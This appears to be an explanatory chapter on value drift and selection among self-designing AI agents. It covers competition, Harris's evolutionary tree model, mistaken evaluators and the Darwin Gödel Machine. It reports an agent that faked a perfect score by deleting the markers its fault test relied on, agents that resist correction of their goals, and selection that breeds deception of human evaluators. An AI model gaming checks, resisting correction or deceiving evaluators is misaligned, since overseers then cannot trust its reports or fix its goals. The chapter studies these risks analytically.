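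An agent that preserves its goal can still cheat in other ways. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess player could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal as an outcome in the world rather than a number in the agent's memory.

Goal preservation may be harmful even when it works. A realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal. If its designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges any later values to be worse by its current ones. Its values would then settle before they became as detailed as the designers intended.

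### What competition could remove

If many agents compete, those that protect their values may lose to others whose values are better suited to winning. Nick Bostrom explored this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which imagines a society of software minds that can copy themselves quickly. Minds that spend resources on play, art or friendship grow more slowly than those that spend everything on work and reproduction. Over time, selection could eliminate play, art and friendship, and perhaps even conscious experience if unconscious systems did the same work with fewer resources. The resulting society could be extremely productive and contain almost nothing that people value. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a single authority able to control competition.

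A common reply is that patient agents can compete now and pursue their other goals later. Suppose two groups of agents start at the same size. One doubles each period, while the other spends resources on art, so its growth factor is 1 per cent smaller. After 50 periods, enough for one agent in the first group to become a quadrillion, the second group's share of the total has fallen from 50 to 38 per cent. After 500, it is below 1 per cent. If the second group instead puts off making art until growth has ended, it only has to use resources to store the goal. If that reduces its growth factor by one part in a billion, then after 500 periods it is smaller than the first group by less than one part in a million.

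A real population would run out of matter before it could double 500 times. This limits the effect of selection during expansion, though competition may continue afterwards if agents can replace one another.

The reply depends on agents being able to secure their values without using many resources. If they can, competition still decides which agents get resources, but it no longer changes what each agent wants, so the existing mixture of values could last indefinitely. But suppose an agent must spend a tenth of its resources checking that each successor shares its values. An agent that is happy with any successful successor can skip the check and grow faster. Selection would then favour some carelessness about values, though not total carelessness, because a trait that successors don't inherit can't spread. Values might then keep changing instead of settling.

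In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse when discussing competition. The first arises in an arms race, where every side would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement could help them all. The second and harder problem is that some values may be inherently better at winning. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", agents that want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust will burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something else can't copy this strategy without destroying the resources it needs, and it has little to offer a locust in exchange for slowing down.

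Locusts are the clearest case in which competition would produce simple values, since they have only one goal, though their behaviour might still be complicated. Carlsmith suggests that intelligence and cooperation could survive among the winners because they are useful. He also thinks the best futures would probably need considerable limits on such competition, even though a power strong enough to impose them could be oppressive.

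These arguments are thought experiments, and much depends on facts nobody knows, such as how hard it is to check a successor and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. By these arguments, selection would simplify an agent's values only if pursuing what it values put it at a disadvantage, postponing that pursuit did not remove the disadvantage, and competition lasted long enough for the disadvantage to matter.

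### Evolution on an endless tree

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a more exact account of selection among agents that design their successors. In standard models of biological evolution, mutations are random and can reverse. An AI might instead design a successor very different from itself, and its later descendants may never return to the old design. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs on an infinite tree, where each program's branches lead to the successors it might design.

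People control how much computing power each program's descendants receive. This amount is the program's *fitness*, f. If program n designs program m with probability Q, the amount of m in the next generation is

amount of m = Q × f(n) × amount of n.

According to a theorem in biology by Ronald Fisher, average fitness rises when there is no mutation, and each generation's increase equals the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next average is 2.5. This increase is the first term of the Price equation. The second term is the average change in fitness from parents to offspring. It is zero when offspring are exact copies, but in biology mutation usually makes it negative.

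Even in biology, the fittest design may not win when there is mutation. Harris describes a model in which a population on a high, narrow fitness peak competes with one on a lower, broader peak. Offspring from the narrow peak often land in the unfit region around it. Suppose designs vary in two dimensions and the typical mutation is as large as the narrow peak's width. By Harris's formula, the population there grows at 38 per cent of the peak's full rate. A population on a peak ten times as wide grows at 90 per cent of that peak's full rate, so it wins even if its peak is only half as high. Similarly, a value system that still works after a clumsy redesign might outlast one that works better but only if every detail survives.

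On Harris's tree, fitness can fall forever. If each program designs only one successor, with half its own fitness, the fitnesses run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Selection can't stop the decline because there is never more than one kind of program to select from. Real designers would presumably try to avoid this, but the model doesn't assume that they succeed.

A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown threefold and B's has grown 512-fold. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the *lineage exponent*, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's lineage exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's line.

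### What locking adds

Harris then adds a condition called *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η > 0 of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If reachable fitness has an upper limit f*, then average fitness converges to f*, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to f*.

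For example, suppose f* is 2 and η is 10 per cent. Divide the population into locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 and everything else. In the second group, programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness can multiply by up to 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring move to the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most 1.8. So the second group grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Somewhere on the tree is a program with a fitness of, say, 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation. Over 500 generations, the ratio of these copies to the second group grows by a factor of more than 400,000. The same argument works for thresholds closer and closer to 2.

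Under the weaker condition that every program has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris proves only that the long-run growth factor is at least η × f*. Average fitness can keep rising and falling, because one generation may lose the fitness that the previous one preserved.

Locking resembles the absorbing states that random revision can reach, but here selection determines which locked designs become common. Locking is also stricter than goal preservation because it stops all improvement, whereas a realistic agent can keep improving its skills while protecting its goals.

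Even with locking, the mix of programs doesn't have to settle. In one of Harris's examples, a series of new designs has fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each design leaves some locked copies and also leads to the next design. Average fitness approaches 1, and almost every program is eventually a locked copy. But later designs always overtake earlier ones, so the population keeps changing even though each locked line never changes. Measuring only fitness would miss this, because average fitness barely rises once it is close to 1.

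The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can be so successful that its offspring outnumber all earlier programs, and most of those offspring may be useless. This can keep happening, so unfit programs may repeatedly make up a large part of the population.

The model's programs can't communicate, form alliances, combine their code or adjust their designs to what others are doing. Interactions of this kind kept changing the pressures on Tierra's programs, so convergence may be less likely among real agents than on the tree.

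### Whether the fittest values are simple

Harris's theorem is about fitness, and two programs with the same fitness can have very different values. Suppose a program with one goal and a program with 100 goals both have the maximum fitness of 2. Their locked copies grow equally fast, so neither can displace the other. If they start in equal numbers but the extra goals reduce the second program's fitness to 1.99, the single-goal program is about 150 times as common after 1,000 generations. If people give more computing power to programs that balance many considerations, the program with 100 goals becomes more common instead.

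Selection can also add traits that nobody wanted. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If capability can contribute up to 5 and deception up to 3, the maximum fitness is 8, and a program can reach it only by maximizing both. Under locking, the population therefore becomes highly capable and highly deceptive. Harris assumes that the two traits evolve independently, but capable programs may find it easier to deceive, which would probably make the problem worse.

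Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. It could also make the programs' values simpler. A test usually measures a few things, and selection will tend to remove other goals if they use up resources, as it removed the virus's unused genes.

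### Searching faster for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study what happens when agents search for improvements but the evaluator is mistaken. In their model, each generation chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds. Suppose action A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A family line does best in the long run if 60 per cent of its members choose A, because a line that always chose A would die out the first time it failed. If a share f chooses A, the growth lost per generation compared with the best line is

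0.6 × ln(0.6/f) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/(1 − f)).

In each generation, an agent creates n variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random part of the gap between the current behaviour and the target, up to a maximum share ρ. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a further share λ of what remains. If U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, then

new gap = (1 − λ) × (1 − ρU) × old gap.

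More variants make a large U more likely, so the gap shrinks faster. Lo and Zhao prove that this also holds when the evaluator's target is wrong. The agent approaches that target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and it keeps improving by the evaluator's measure.

Suppose 40 per cent of a line's members choose A at first, and the evaluator wrongly favours 90 per cent. With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, closing 99 per cent of the gap between 40 and 90 typically takes 44 generations by learning alone, 11 with one variant per generation and about six with ten. The line's growth improves briefly until the share choosing A reaches 60 per cent, then gets worse. The growth lost per generation, measured on a logarithmic scale, is about 8 per cent at the start and 31 per cent at the end.

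The population as a whole can recover if some lines already behave correctly and ignore the evaluator, since these lines grow faster in the real world. But the correction is slowest for small mistakes. If the evaluator favours 58 per cent instead of 60, the correct lines gain less than a tenth of a per cent on the others per generation, and take about 1,200 generations to grow by a factor of 2.7 relative to them. An error in values that makes little difference to success could therefore last a very long time. If there are no correct lines at the start, nothing in the model corrects the error.

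The theorem concerns one number, so it can't show whether the wrong target is simple. It does show how self-directed change can settle quickly at a fixed point the designers never intended. The theorem also assumes that every variant moves towards the target. Random edits to a real agent would often move away from it, so more search would probably help less than it does in the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

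Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that designs its successors by editing its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work. Its language model stays the same. The system is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed as a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Such proofs are rarely possible for complicated programs, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

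The system keeps an archive of past agents. In each round, it picks some of them as parents, preferring those that score well and have few offspring. Each parent writes a modified version of itself, and the system tests the new agent on programming problems. If the agent still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent, improved much less. If that version made a poor change, every later agent inherited it, whereas the full system could go back to an older agent and try something else. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. The same was true in the line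 that led to Avida's hardest function.

The archive works somewhat like Harris's locked copies, because a bad generation can't erase earlier progress. But archived agents can still become parents, so the archive also preserves variety. In this respect it is closer to a minimal criterion than to a contest that only the best agent survives.

The benchmark was fixed, so the measured gains had a ceiling, and the experiment couldn't show open-endedness. It also provides little evidence about values, because the scores measured how many problems an agent solved, and an agent's priorities could have changed considerably without affecting its score.

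In one run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce a fault in which the agent reported using tools that it hadn't used. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect the fault, without fixing the fault itself. Like H59 in Eurisko, it changed the evidence instead of doing the work. Keeping the scoring code out of the agent's reach didn't prevent this, because the agent could still change what that code measured.

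### Letting the tests change too

Later self-improving agents have changed more than their own code. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what else evolves. In some, agents learn from one another. GEA, for example, evolves a whole group of agents as a unit, so one agent's failures can guide changes to the others. In others, the tasks change. Socratic-SWE turns records of its earlier attempts into new software repair problems, and RLAnything revises the tasks, the agent and the reward together.

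These changes address the weakness of a fixed benchmark, since an agent that has solved its current tasks can get harder ones. But they make it harder to tell whether the agent is improving. If the tests get easier as the agent changes, its scores can rise while its work gets worse.

Zong and colleagues describe a further stage, in which the system also rewrites the procedure by which it evolves. They suggest that this could lead to open-endedness, which they define as the procedure continuing to change and the system's ability to adapt growing without limit. Neither condition requires new values. A procedure that alternated between two versions would keep changing, and a chess player could keep getting better at adapting without wanting anything except to win.

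Tests that an agent writes for itself may also miss violations of values it has already lost. Suppose the errand agent builds its tests from its own recorded failures. If an earlier revision removed its concern for privacy, the agent won't record a leaked address as a failure, so it won't write a test to catch the next leak.
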